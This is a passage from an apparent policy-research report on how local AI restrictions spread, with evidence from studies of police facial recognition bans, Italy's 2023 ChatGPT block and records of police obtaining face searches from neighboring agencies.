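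DellaVigna and Kim score each kind of similarity between states on a common scale. For a state that has not yet adopted a policy, they take the third of other states most similar to it in one respect, such as location, and compare the number that have adopted the policy with the number expected by chance. Suppose that 16 states have adopted it. If 5 of them are among the 15 nearest, about as many as expected by chance, the score is close to 0. If 10 are, the score is close to 1. A score below 0 means that fewer similar states have adopted the policy than expected by chance. A logit model then estimates how strongly each score predicts adoption.

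In the 1970s, the coefficient was 0.36 for geography and 0.10 for similarity in presidential voting. By the 2010s, the coefficient for geography had changed little, to 0.42, but the one for voting had risen to 0.48. For states where one party held the governorship and both legislative chambers, the strongest predictor in the 2010s was adoption by other states under the same party's control, at 0.64. A score near 1 rather than 0 multiplies the odds of adoption by about 1.9 for same-party states and about 1.5 for nearby ones. In states with divided government, adoption by other divided states did not predict adoption.

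Voters' opinions may explain part of this, since states with similar electorates may want similar laws. When DellaVigna and Kim added survey measures of policy views and data on migration between states, the coefficient on presidential voting for the 2000s and 2010s fell from 0.41 to 0.29, while the coefficient on party control fell only from 0.58 to 0.55. They take this as a sign of top-down influence from the parties.

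DellaVigna and Kim also looked at what happened when a state moved from divided to single-party control. Since 1990, this change has raised the yearly chance of adopting a policy that fits the new majority's politics by about 2 percentage points, relative to policies that lean the other way. Before 1990, it had no such effect. This is their best evidence that party control itself changes what states adopt, because they treat their other results as descriptions of which states follow which.

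Party can outweigh need when states decide whether to adopt a policy, as it did with Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. Under the Affordable Care Act of 2010, the federal government offered to pay nearly all the cost of extending the program to more adults. Republican-voting states were slower to accept, although a larger share of their residents would have benefited. When Medicaid began in the 1960s, states' politics did not predict how quickly they joined.

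Economists had published estimates of the effects of 53 of the policies, which DellaVigna and Kim used to classify most of the 53 as effective or ineffective. Party had become an important predictor of adoption for both groups. It might have mattered less for the effective policies if states had mainly copied what worked, so the result counts against the idea that good evidence alone will spread a policy from one party's states to the other's. It doesn't show that legislators ignore results, because states could follow their party and still prefer those of its policies that work, and the study has no effectiveness data for most of its sample.

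Shipan and Volden found no clear effect of single-party control on smoking laws before 2000, which fits this history. A similar study of state AI laws today would need to give party much more weight. DellaVigna and Kim leave open whether cities have polarized in the same way. Limits on facial recognition don't divide neatly by party, since a Republican-controlled legislature passed Montana's 2023 warrant law.

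### What officials do with evidence

Studies of adoption can only infer what officials were thinking. Experiments can provide more direct evidence by giving information to some officials but not others, then comparing what the two groups do.

*Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion* (Butler, Volden and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments inside national surveys of US municipal officials. The officials read short descriptions of another city's policy on zoning or home foreclosures and could ask to learn more. Those whose ideology inclined them against the policy were relatively unwilling to do so. This bias weakened when the description stressed that the policy had succeeded, or that officials from their own party had adopted it elsewhere. A city that wants others to learn from its facial recognition ban might therefore reach some of the ban's natural opponents with a clear account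 of good results. However, officials who ask for more information about a policy may still not vote for it.

Officials also choose whom to learn from. *City Learning*, a survey of US mayors, reports that mayors sometimes choose respected cities with very capable governments over nearby or similar ones. San Francisco's experience with a ban may therefore get more attention than a small town's, even if the town's police relied more heavily on face searches and it provides a better test.

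The strongest evidence that research can change policy comes from Brazil. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with officials from 2,150 municipalities. In one experiment, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations. They valued studies with larger samples more highly, and they changed their beliefs when they saw the findings. They didn't distinguish between studies from rich and poor countries, which suggests that they cared more about a study's size than about whether it came from a place like their own.

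The other experiment tested whether information changed what municipalities did. According to Columbia Business School, the researchers invited a large group of mayors to a session at the annual convention of Brazil's National Confederation of Municipalities. The mayors heard about research on letters reminding people to pay their taxes and received a printed summary. After 15 to 24 months, the session had raised the probability that a municipality was sending such letters by 10 percentage points, or about 33 percent. This implies that roughly 30 percent would have been sending them without the session.

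That is a large effect for one meeting. But reminder letters are cheap and simple, they bring in money, and few voters object to them, so a mayor can start sending them without much opposition from the council. A facial recognition ban takes a tool away from the police in the hope of preventing harms that are hard to count. The Brazilian results show what can happen when evidence is clear and easy to act on, so they are probably closer to an upper limit than to a forecast for AI restrictions.

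US cities have been slower to act even on their own results. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) followed up on 73 randomized trials that 30 cities ran from 2015 to 2019 with a national "nudge unit", a team that tests small changes in how governments communicate with residents. They asked the 67 city departments that had run the trials whether they were using the versions they had tested. The departments had adopted a tested version in only 27 percent of cases.

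The strength of the evidence made surprisingly little difference to whether cities adopted a change. Collins reports in *The illusion of evidence-based nudges* that cities adopted 25 percent of the changes that appeared to make things worse, 25 percent of those with positive but statistically uncertain results, and 30 percent of those with clearly positive results. Adoption rose from 17 percent for the third of trials with the smallest effects to 38 percent for the third with the largest. Cities may have paid some attention to results, but with so few trials the difference could be due to chance.

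A better predictor was whether the trial had changed a message the city already sent or had created a new one. Cities were much more likely to keep changes to existing messages. The same pattern held for electronic messages, which cost nothing extra to send, so DellaVigna and colleagues conclude that organizational inertia is a likelier reason than the cost of new mailings. A change to a yearly letter goes out again the next year without anyone having to decide on it. Researchers and practitioners who predicted the results expected cities to rely on the evidence more than the cities did.

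These cities chose to run the trials, the results came from their own residents, and random assignment made the comparisons credible. A council reading about another city's ban would have none of these advantages. Since the cities still adopted barely a quarter of what they tested, a report from another city is unlikely to change much by itself. It is more likely to influence officials if it arrives when they must make a decision anyway, such as when a moratorium expires or when Seattle's council conducts its required evaluation of the police camera pilot.

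Inertia also complicates the tobacco studies' treatment of rare repeals as a sign of success, because a city may keep a law that nobody has a strong reason to revisit, whether or not it works. A facial recognition ban that barely hinders the police, since other agencies run their searches, could stay on the books for years through inertia alone.

### When the central government runs the pilots

In all these cases, local governments decided for themselves what to try. China's central government has instead organized policy pilots for decades, testing reforms in selected places before deciding whether to extend them nationwide. In principle, this solves several problems that theorists see in American federalism. Localities can't wait for others to go first, and the government that will use the results is involved from the start.

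Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, collected data on pilots since 1980 and found that, despite central direction, more than 80 percent of the experiments used sites that were economically more developed than other places. Politicians hoping for promotion also put extra resources into making their pilots succeed, and other localities could not match that effort when the policy went national. The central government did not fully correct for either problem when it judged the results, so national policies were based partly on results from conditions that most of the country lacked.

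The uneven choice of places is a form of site selection bias, like the one in Allcott's energy trials. The extra effort is a different problem, because it can distort the result even at a typical site. A US city might make a similar effort by paying for more detectives or better cameras while its ban has national attention. If its robbery figures held steady, another city would need to know about that spending before expecting the same result from a ban alone.

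China's central government followed the pilots and could act on them nationwide, while most American local laws have no audience with that power. The pilots show that even an attentive central government can draw the wrong lesson.

### How far the tobacco findings carry over

Research on AI laws is at an early stage. Parinandi and colleagues (2024) studied the politics and content of state AI bills, which researchers can examine before anyone knows the laws' effects. The tobacco studies remain the best guide to how local laws affect state ones, although AI restrictions differ from smoking laws in several important ways.

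There are far fewer local AI restrictions than there were local smoking laws. Shipan and Volden could compare states where no city had a smoking law with states where local laws covered as much as two-thirds of the population. Only 23 local jurisdictions have facial recognition laws, by the Security Industry Association's count, so coverage in most states is zero or close to it. A model like the one from 2006 would have little variation to measure, and an estimate near zero would reflect the lack of data more than how legislatures respond to local laws.

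The finding about professionalism seems the most likely to carry over, because it rests on time and staff, which AI makes more important, if anything. A part-time legislator can easily understand a ban on smoking in restaurants, but it takes more work to see why a ban on owning facial recognition software might not stop searches that use someone else's software. On this reasoning, local bans are most likely to snowball into state law in states like California, where San Francisco, Oakland and Berkeley all restricted the technology and legislators earn some of the highest salaries in the country. In states with part-time legislatures, a few city bans might instead satisfy the residents who cared most.

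Spillovers between towns probably work differently for bans on police use of AI than for smoking laws. A restaurant under a local smoking law could lose customers to the next town, which gave its owner a reason to want a statewide rule. A police department that can have the next town run its searches has little reason to ask the legislature to extend the ban to its neighbors, and good reason to oppose an extension. Displacement would therefore remove one of the pressures that helped smoking laws spread from towns to states.

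Shipan and Volden suggest, without testing it, that local laws are more likely to snowball into a state law where cities have only limited power over a problem, because advocates then regard a local law as a partial victory. This fits facial recognition well. Groups that supported a city's ban can ask for a wider law by pointing to searches by the county sheriff, the state police or the FBI, which the ban does not cover. Whether they succeed may depend on their strength in the state capital, as it seems to have for health groups seeking laws on cigarette packs.

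The effects of smoking laws were also easier to observe than those of facial recognition bans. Diners could see whether people still smoked in a restaurant, and owners could check their receipts within months. State legislators could therefore learn something about a smoking law by visiting a city that had one. They would learn little about a facial recognition ban from a visit, because they could not see police asking other agencies to run searches, or observe wrongful arrests that the ban had prevented.

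## Measured changes in crime and work after bans

*Facing the Facts* (Taliaferro, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at the University of Virginia, uses crime statistics to study eight Massachusetts cities and towns that banned police facial recognition between June 2019 and December 2021. Massachusetts had more municipal bans than any other state, and almost all of its police departments report individual incidents to the same federal database. The thesis could therefore use a difference-in-differences design to compare the eight places with the other 285 in a group of 293, using data from 2017 to 2023.

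The study tests whether facial recognition deters crime. If it makes offenders more likely to get caught, crime should rise when police can no longer use it. Eleven of the twelve crime measures showed no detectable change. The exception was vandalism, which rose by 4.2 incidents per 100,000 residents a month relative to places without a ban. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from -0.7 to 9.2, so the data are consistent with anything from a slight fall to a large rise.

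### The rise in vandalism

The vandalism result is significant only at the 10 percent level. Even if bans had no effect on crime, twelve tests at that level would produce 1.2 false positives on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 72 percent, but they aren't fully independent because one of the twelve measures is total property crime. A simple correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which would require a p-value below about 0.008. The p-value for vandalism is about 0.09.

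Taliaferro also tried a newer method designed for laws that start at different times. Simpler methods can compare a city that bans later with one that already has a ban, which distorts the estimate. With the newer method and monthly data, the rise in vandalism shrank to 1.6 per 100,000, with a standard error of 1.7, so the true change could easily be zero. The same analysis found that robberies fell by 3.3 a month, significant at the 1 percent level. This is hard to believe, because the thesis reports only 2.6 robberies a month in these places before the bans.

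A third analysis compared crime in 14 cities across the country just before and after their bans. Vandalism rose when the comparison covered one, two or three days on each side of the ban, but fell when it covered 14 or 30 days. Robbery rose in the 30-day comparison, the opposite of the monthly result for Massachusetts. It is also unclear why a council vote would change vandals' behavior by the next day. Two of the cities don't belong in the sample. Baltimore's moratorium did not bind its police, and Seattle was included because of a King County ban that did not cover the city's police department.

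The thesis has two lists of ban dates, which disagree for six of the eight Massachusetts places. Four of the differences range from a day to ten weeks, but Cambridge's dates differ by five months and Springfield's by more than eleven. A timeline from the ACLU of Massachusetts (2023) puts Cambridge's ban in January 2020 and Springfield's in February 2020, so each list is wrong about one of them. The main comparison counted nearly all of Springfield's first year under the ban as time without one, if it used the dates listed for it.

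Evidence from Chicago also gives little support to a link between facial recognition bans and vandalism. If banning the technology increases vandalism, adopting it should reduce vandalism. *A Quantitative Analysis on Impact of Facial Recognition Technology on Chicago Crime* (Gao, 2021), a University of Chicago thesis, compared Chicago with Milwaukee after Chicago's police began using a system in 2013. It found no relationship between the system and criminal damage, homicide, robbery or assault. Motor vehicle theft was lower in Chicago after the change, but it did not rise in Massachusetts after the bans. The increase in vandalism is probably due to chance.

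### What the study could have detected

The other eleven results would be more informative if the study had been able to detect effects of a plausible size. Researchers often describe a study's sensitivity by the smallest true effect it would detect 80 percent of the time. An estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5 percent level. For 80 percent of estimates to be significant, the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors from zero, or 2.8 in total. The standard error for vandalism is 2.52, so the smallest reliably detectable effect is 2.8 × 2.52, or about 7 incidents per 100,000 a month. The statewide mean is 27.8, so a ban would have to raise vandalism by about a quarter for the study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase.

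The same calculation for other crimes, using Taliaferro's estimates, gives the following monthly figures per 100,000 residents.

| Crime | Statewide mean | Estimated change after a ban | Standard error | Smallest reliably detectable change | As a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vandalism | 27.8 | +4.2 | 2.52 | 7.1 | 25% |
| Motor vehicle theft | 8.0 | -0.4 | 0.50 | 1.4 | 18% |
| Burglary | 13.3 | -1.9 | 1.52 | 4.2 | 32% |
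| Aggravated assault | 15.8 | -1.1 | 2.06 | 5.8 | 36% |
| Robbery | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.54 | 1.5 | 45% |
| Shoplifting | 15.0 | -1.5 | 2.87 | 8.0 | 53% |

Even these shares may be too favorable. The thesis reports a mean of 10.1 for vandalism in the eight places before their bans. That is surprisingly low for a group that includes Boston, Worcester and Springfield, the three largest cities in the state, and may reflect a data error. If the mean is correct, the smallest detectable effect on vandalism was 70 percent of the starting level.

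Police probably don't run enough searches to produce effects this large. Detroit's police used facial recognition 28 times in 2024 and nine times in 2025, according to BridgeDetroit, a local news outlet. The 2025 figure was 91 percent lower than the 2023 figure, which implies about 100 searches in 2023, before the department tightened its use under a legal settlement. In a city of 600,000, slightly smaller than Detroit, 7 more acts of vandalism per 100,000 people a month would mean about 500 more a year. If such a city lost 100 searches a year, each would need to have prevented about five acts of vandalism for the Massachusetts study to reliably detect the loss. Detroit used its searches to look for suspects in violent crimes, so they were even less likely to have prevented that much vandalism.

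Many of the places that banned facial recognition may not have been using it. Taliaferro checked them against emails in which officers asked the state to run photographs through its database of driver's license and ID pictures. Boston, Brookline, Cambridge and Somerville appear in those emails, while Easthampton, Northampton, Springfield and Worcester don't. Police in the latter four might have used another system, but there is no evidence that the bans there changed anything. At least five places in the comparison group, including Newton and Revere, had also used the state's system.

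Police could also have used the state database to get around a local ban, unless the ban prohibited requests to other agencies, as Boston's does. By early 2021, Massachusetts had statewide rules too. *All or Nothing*, a law journal article, describes limits on emergency searches and a requirement that police document every search. These rules also applied to police in the comparison places, so from then on the study was comparing places under a ban with places under a milder restriction.

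These problems can quickly hide an effect. Suppose that completely removing facial recognition would raise vandalism by 10 percent, or 2.8 incidents per 100,000 a month. If only four of the eight places had used it, the average effect across all eight would be about 1.4. If detectives in those four replaced 40 percent of their lost searches through other agencies (a diversion share of 0.4), the average would fall to about 0.8. With a standard error of 2.52, the study would have about a 6 percent chance of finding a significant effect, compared with 5 percent if bans did nothing.

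Six of the eight bans passed between December 2019 and July 2020, so most of the post-ban data come from the pandemic, which may have changed crime in Boston differently from crime in small towns. Taliaferro shows that property crime followed similar trends in the two groups, but only up to the first ban in June 2019. Some versions of the analysis end in March 2020, which excludes the pandemic but leaves only a few months with bans in place.

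Taliaferro argues that if facial recognition reduced crime, there would have been a significant shift after the bans, and concludes that police should stop using it until better evidence is available. The results are too imprecise to support the first claim. They make some very large effects unlikely, such as a rise of more than a third in robberies across the eight places, but smaller effects that would matter to a city remain possible in either direction.

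As Taliaferro acknowledges, there is also a reason to expect no deterrent effect even if facial recognition works well. Boston officials said the city had never used it, although the emails showed that its detectives had. Offenders who didn't know police were using it had no reason to behave differently when police stopped. The technology could still have helped detectives solve past crimes, which the thesis did not measure.

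### Solved cases

The clearance rate, the share of recorded crimes that police solve, reflects the purpose of a face search more closely than the crime rate does, but researchers have studied it less when evaluating police technology. Connealy, Arietti and colleagues (2025) observe that most evaluations of surveillance cameras and gunshot detectors have tested whether they prevent crime. Their own study examines the outcomes of shooting investigations.

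Kim and Joo (2025), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement*, did the same for facial recognition bans. They report that clearance rates fell significantly after full bans, by similar amounts across racial and gender groups. This is the most direct evidence that bans hinder police work. The finding is compatible with the Massachusetts results, since police could solve fewer crimes without offenders noticing and committing more.

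The main doubt is whether the bans caused the fall. Many of the cities passed them in 2020 and 2021, during the pandemic and protests against the police, and some were also losing officers. A department with fewer detectives will solve fewer cases whether or not it has facial recognition. If a city ran about a hundred facial recognition searches a year, losing them could noticeably reduce the clearance rate for murder or armed robbery but would barely change the rate for all crimes. A large fall in clearance rates across every type of crime would therefore suggest another cause.

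A lower clearance rate is also ambiguous. Under the FBI's definition, police can clear a case by arresting and charging someone and handing the case to the courts, even if the person turns out to be innocent. A ban that prevents a wrongful arrest can therefore lower the clearance rate. Kim and Joo argue that the similar effects across groups challenge assumptions about bias in the technology. But the concern about bias is mostly that wrongful arrests will be more common in some groups than in others, and clearance rates don't separate wrongful arrests from correct ones.

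No study has estimated how many wrongful arrests the bans prevented. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) gives the yearly number of wrongful arrests from facial recognition in the United States as an example of a harm that is difficult to assess for lack of data. Even public information about which places use the technology goes only up to 2020. A legislator who relied on the published estimates would see that bans may leave more cases unsolved, but not how many wrongful arrests they prevent, which is their main intended benefit.

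*Facing Facts* (Latkowski, 2024), a Georgetown University thesis, also examines how bans affect policing effectiveness. More studies of this kind will add less than their number suggests, because fewer than two dozen cities have passed full bans, most of them within a span of about two years, and studies of the same cities and years will share the same distortions. Data on individual cases would help more. Taliaferro suggests comparing results before and after a ban only for detectives who had used facial recognition, which would at least exclude the many who never did.

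### Evidence from cities that adopted facial recognition

Far more cities have started using facial recognition than have banned it, so studies of adoption can draw on larger samples. The best-known, *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (Johnson and colleagues, *Cities*, 2024), follows 268 cities from 1997 to 2020 and estimates effects from differences in when their police began using the technology. Rates of homicide and felony violence fell after adoption, relative to other cities, and racial disparities in arrests for violent offenses did not grow. The reductions were larger in cities that adopted early, which Johnson and colleagues interpret as a sign that the benefits grow over time.

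That pattern could instead be a sign that something other than the software reduced violence. Facial recognition was much less accurate in the early 2000s than in the following decade, so one might expect the early systems to have achieved the least. Departments that bought it early may also have been well funded and quick to adopt other methods, some of which could have reduced violence. By 2020 only 54 of the 268 cities used the technology, so the results depend heavily on how those cities differed from the rest. The study tests whether the cities had similar trends before adoption, which helps, but the tests can't rule out the effect of a new camera network or homicide unit introduced at the same time as the software.

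An earlier study by some of the same researchers, Johnson, Johnson and McCurdy (2022), compared 1,136 cities in 2016. It found that facial recognition use was associated with greater racial disparity in arrests, with higher rates for Black people and lower rates for white people. The two studies don't strictly contradict each other, because the later one considers only arrests for violent offenses. But comparing different cities in one year can make a long-standing difference between them look like an effect of the technology. The later study follows the same cities over time, which removes the influence of any difference that stays constant.

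Neither study measures the effect of a ban. Adopting facial recognition may bring training, cameras and staff that remain after a council prohibits the software, so a ban would not necessarily reverse the effects of adoption. The cities studied also differ from those that passed bans. If the reductions in violence are real, they are a better guide to what a city that uses the software heavily might lose from a ban than to what a place like Northampton, with no recorded use, lost.

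### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

A ban on another kind of AI, ChatGPT, produced much better data. Italy's data protection authority blocked it at the start of April 2023 over privacy concerns, and OpenAI restored access on April 28 after responding to them. The block was national rather than local, but it removed a widely used tool from everyone in Italy on a known date, while people in nearby countries kept it. It also ended on a known date, so researchers could check whether any change reversed.

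GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, publicly records the time of each change to an open project. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used these records to compare over 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France. They finished the draft before Italy's ChatGPT block ended. In the first two working days of the block, the probability that programmers who listed an employer or other organization would release a new version of a program on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, about half the average of 2.4 percent. The drop disappeared over the next three working days. Broader measures of activity showed no significant change even at first.

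In the draft, Kreitmeir and Raschky also examined how people got around the block. One way was a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a user appear to be in another country. They used data on Google searches about VPNs in other EU countries to estimate what Italian search interest would have been without the block. On Monday, April 3, the first working day of the block, Italian interest was 52 points above that estimate on Google's normalized scale. It returned to normal over the next three days, as one would expect if people soon found a workaround. Use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, rose by about 9 percent over the week among people connecting through unlisted entry points, which are harder to block. Ordinary Tor connections barely changed.

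Monthly data would have hidden most of this. The searches peaked and faded within a week, and an April average would have mixed the two days of disruption with the recovery. Police departments can adapt just as quickly. If a department needed a week after a ban to arrange for another agency to run its searches, monthly crime counts would not show the interruption or the new arrangement.

People who searched for a VPN may never have used one to reach ChatGPT, and many employers prohibit VPNs on their networks. Researchers could not link the Google or Tor figures to individual programmers, so the share of lost ChatGPT use that returned through circumvention is unknown.

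The effect on programmers' work is even less certain. Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced their draft with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a study of more than 36,000 users that added Spain to the comparison and used broader measures of output. In the four working days after the block began, Italian programmers overall were about as likely as before to produce something on a given day. Among less experienced programmers, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, the chance of recording any output rose by 1.9 percentage points from an average of 23.4%, but this result did not hold up after a correction for multiple tests. Project owners also accepted more of their proposed changes, and that result did hold up. To explain these gains, Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners had been losing time to errors in ChatGPT's code that they couldn't easily spot.

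Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, found the opposite for beginners. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for the eight weeks before the block, the four weeks of the block and the four weeks after. Productivity, measured by the number of projects started, code updates and proposed changes, fell by 6.4 percent during the block. It fell by 15.2 percent among the quarter of users who had joined most recently, with no significant change among the others. Overall productivity returned to its earlier level after the block ended.

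Both teams studied the same ChatGPT block using data from the same website. One looked at four working days and the other at four weeks, and the shorter period may miss work that takes longer to finish. Kreitmeir and Raschky measured whether a user did anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted how much each user did in a week. They also defined beginners differently. Losing ChatGPT probably slowed some programmers down over a longer period, since the larger and longer study has more data on output. But the studies disagree about beginners, so it remains unclear who gained and who lost, even with daily records of tens of thousands of people.

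If some Italians kept using ChatGPT through a VPN, the 6.4 percent drop measured in the later study would understate the effect of losing it. Bonabi and colleagues tested for this by repeating their analysis with only the first week of the block, when they thought few people would have had time to set up a VPN, and got similar results. But Kreitmeir and Raschky's figures show that interest in VPNs peaked on the first working day. This makes the first week a poor choice for a period without circumvention and weakens the test.

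Programmers could also have switched to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that Italy did not block. Bonabi and colleagues reasoned that if many had done so, productivity would have fallen less in programming languages that Copilot fully supported. It fell by 5.2 percent in those languages and 8.5 percent in the others. They considered the results similar and found no evidence of substantial switching. However, switching would produce a difference in this direction, and the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate amount of it. Researchers could run a comparable test for police by checking whether a facial recognition ban had less effect on cases where detectives could use license plate readers instead.

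*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* states that it supersedes the 2023 draft, which gave the first estimate from Italy. But *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025) still cites the draft for a significant drop in coding productivity that ended only when users found ways around the block. A lawmaker looking for evidence on the Italian block could easily find the draft first.

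## Police records of searches run by neighboring agencies

Emails, internal reports and public testimony can sometimes show whether a ban ended facial recognition searches or moved them to neighboring agencies. In San Francisco, Austin and Milwaukee, they show that police got or sought searches from agencies outside the city's control. This violated city rules in San Francisco and Austin.

### San Francisco

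The most detailed official account is a letter from the San Francisco Police Department (2023) to the city's Board of Supervisors, sent in February as an addendum to the department's first annual surveillance report. The letter describes four requests for face searches that two officers, identified only as A and B, made after the ban took effect.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 15, 2019 | The ban takes effect |
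| May 20, 2020 | Officer A sends a fusion center photos from a robbery |
| May 28, 2020 | Officer A sends it photos from another robbery and an assault |
| September 17, 2020 | The department holds its first training on the law |
| January 28, 2021 | A bulletin tells all members that using outside results is unlawful, with very narrow exceptions |
| June 17, 2021 | Officer B sends a fusion center images from a stabbing |
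| June 23, 2021 | Officer B sends the same images to police in neighboring Daly City |

Officer A may not have known about the ban, since the first training came 14 months after it took effect. Officer B's requests are harder to excuse because they came more than four months after the bulletin. None of the four requests produced a match.

MacMillan's (2024) Washington Post investigation drew on the same letter but counted "at least five" searches. The counts probably differ because Officer A sent photos from two separate crimes on May 28, 2020, and the department counted them as one request. The letter's summary also refers to three criminal incidents, although its details describe four. Two months after the Post's story, Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use* reported six admitted violations. With counts this small, a researcher relying on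 a secondhand figure could be off by half.

Internal affairs investigated Officer A, and the city's Department of Police Accountability investigated Officer B. In April 2023 the San Francisco Board of Supervisors voted 9 to 0 to accept that year's reports. Its resolution, *Annual Surveillance Report Regarding Surveillance Technology*, notes the four requests and the police department's promise of better training. A police spokesman told MacMillan that the requests had violated the ordinance and that the department had not authorized them. He would not say whether it had disciplined anyone.

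The letter covers only requests, so it leaves out the best-known case. In 2020 the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, the region's fusion center, sent San Francisco's police a face match after the department circulated a bulletin about a gun suspect. The police told The Markup that several officers had already recognized the suspect. Under the San Francisco Administrative Code, accidentally receiving a match like this is not a violation if the department did not ask for it and logs it in the annual report. The addendum does not list this match.

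Chesa Boudin, a former district attorney of the city, told MacMillan he had seen evidence that the police commonly got around the ban in this way. Officers sent "be on the lookout" fliers to other departments, which might run the photos through their own software and send back a name. The police spokesman called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory". The fusion center's director, Mike Sena, told The Markup that the center runs a face search whenever it gets an identification request, so a flier could easily lead to one. The officer's intention is much harder to establish, because an officer who only hoped that a colleague would recognize the suspect could send the same flier.

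In July 2024 Secure Justice, a nonprofit whose director helped draft the ordinance, sued the city. Records cited in the lawsuit show at least six more officers making at least seven more requests, according to a San Francisco Standard article excerpted in *Speed Read*, the newsletter of the biometrics trade group IBIA. Some officers titled their emails "Facial Recognition". If the records are accurate and all seven requests fall within the period the letter covers, the department reported 4 of at least 11 requests.

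Secure Justice wants a court order against further use of facial recognition and an audit covering five years, according to KALW's *A recent lawsuit claims SFPD is violating facial recognition bans* (2024). Its director, Brian Hofer, argues in Davis Vanguard's *Secure Justice Sues SFPD for Violating Facial Recognition Ban* that the violations cast doubt on every case the police have sent to prosecutors since the ban began. That seems too broad, since the handful of known searches produced no match, but nobody can say which other cases involved a search. The lawsuit was still pending in autumn 2025, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

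48 Hills' *A move to undermine SF's law that controls police surveillance* (2025) explains that the ordinance allows such lawsuits if the city fails to correct a violation within 30 days of receiving notice, and that a winning plaintiff can recover legal fees. In September 2025, three supervisors proposed ending the fee awards. Matt Dorsey, the lead sponsor, said the awards encouraged "baseless but costly lawsuits". Courts had rejected an earlier suit by EFF and the ACLU over police use of a business district's cameras. But fee awards also affect how much evidence becomes public, because the Secure Justice lawsuit publicized requests that the police had apparently left out of their own report.

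These records cannot show that the ban caused officers to seek searches from other agencies. The department had stopped testing facial recognition itself in 2017, but it is unclear how often its officers asked the fusion center for searches before the ban, so the later requests may have continued an existing practice. EFF requested documents about face recognition and the department's relationship with the center, and the city's public records appeals body ruled unanimously that the police had failed to respond adequately.

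There are also few records from after the addendum. The San Francisco Police Department's website lists annual reports for 2023 on plate readers, gunshot detectors and cameras owned by others, but no separate report on facial recognition. Officers may have stopped asking for searches, or the department may have stopped finding out about them.

### Austin

Austin's city council passed a resolution restricting facial recognition in June 2020. City employees may not use the technology or information obtained from it unless the city manager approves the use because of an imminent threat or danger. Police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles to the north, had access to Clearview AI, a facial recognition service that searches billions of images taken from social media and other websites.

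MacMillan found that Austin's police had received the results of at least 13 searches from Leander's police. Between May 2022 and January 2024, Austin's police emailed Leander's police at least six times to explicitly request a search. In at least seven other cases, Leander's police sent results, but it wasn't clear that anyone had asked for them. Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others* describes all 13 as requests, although the emails don't prove that they all were.

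One Leander officer ran most of the searches, and Austin police passed his name around as someone who could help. In December 2022 a detective wrote to him that the robbery unit had recommended him. The practice seems to have been common knowledge in at least one Austin unit, whereas San Francisco's letter describes two officers acting in a few cases.

Some of Austin's searches also produced names. One officer replied "That's him!" to an array of photos, and prosecutors later charged the man with aggravated assault. Another search identified a suspect in an armed robbery of a convenience store, who told MacMillan that he was innocent. Prosecutors pointed to a matching hand tattoo and to his clothing in a social media video. Both men were awaiting trial in May 2024, so it was too early to tell whether the searches had identified the right people.

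Clearview's own rules did not prevent this. The company prohibits police customers from sharing their access with other agencies, and in 2023 it told them it would restrict the feature for exporting results. The Leander officer appears to have copied images into emails several times, even after that announcement.

Austin's police said that neither the department nor the city had authorized the searches, and began reviewing the cases. Two years later, on April 23, the council adopted a wider surveillance ordinance, according to Citizen Portal's *Austin Council adopts 'Trust Act' to add privacy reviews*. A February resolution, the City of Austin's *Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) Act* (2026), had set out what the ordinance should contain. The resolution does not mention Leander, but some of its terms are relevant to what happened there. Departments would need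 the council's approval to use surveillance technology "or the information it provides" in a new way, or to make an agreement with an outside body to share either. Facial recognition that conflicts with city policy would stay forbidden.

The February text requires an annual report that covers violations, but it organizes the report around technologies the council approved in the previous fiscal year. A search that Leander runs for the city's police uses a technology the council never approved, so it would have no obvious place in the report.

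Grassroots Leadership's *Civil rights groups call for Austin to ban law enforcement's use* cites data published by BuzzFeed that tied between 11 and 50 Clearview searches to Austin police, apparently from before the restriction. The department replied that its technology unit did not know of Clearview, though individual officers could have used it without telling anyone.

These figures allow a very rough estimate of the diversion share, the part of a city's lost searches that other agencies take over. The estimate assumes that the 11 to 50 searches all took place in one year and that the restriction ended them. It also assumes that Leander ran its 13 searches within the 20 months covered by the emailed requests, or 7.8 a year, and had run none for Austin before. The share would then be between 0.16 (7.8/50) and 0.71 (7.8/11). The restriction would have removed most of the searches at the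 low end of that range, but less than a third at the high end. The true range is wider because the one-year period is a guess and 13 is a minimum.

### Milwaukee

Milwaukee's police were under no ban when they began having other agencies run facial recognition searches for them. They sent images to agencies approved to use the technology, and first disclosed this in April 2025. Their chief of staff said the practice began before she arrived in late 2022, but *Facing Pushback, MPD Halts Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (Jannene, 2026) reports that the department's records of it go back only to 2024 and that managers gave instructions verbally.

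According to Morales and Gutierrez, the ACLU of Wisconsin learned in November 2025 that the police had used neighboring agencies' systems in 18 investigations. If that number came from the department's records, it leaves out more than a year of use. Nothing had yet been restricted, so the 18 investigations are not displacement. They show that a department may use a neighbor's system simply because it has none of its own, which is another reason to doubt that San Francisco's ban caused the requests there.

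The lack of a written policy also kept elected officials from intervening. A 2023 state law lets Milwaukee's council change a police procedure by a two-thirds vote, but only once a procedure exists. The same law took away the Fire and Police Commission's power to make policy, though the commission could still issue directives to the chief. Its members were openly discussing one when he banned all use on February 6, 2026.

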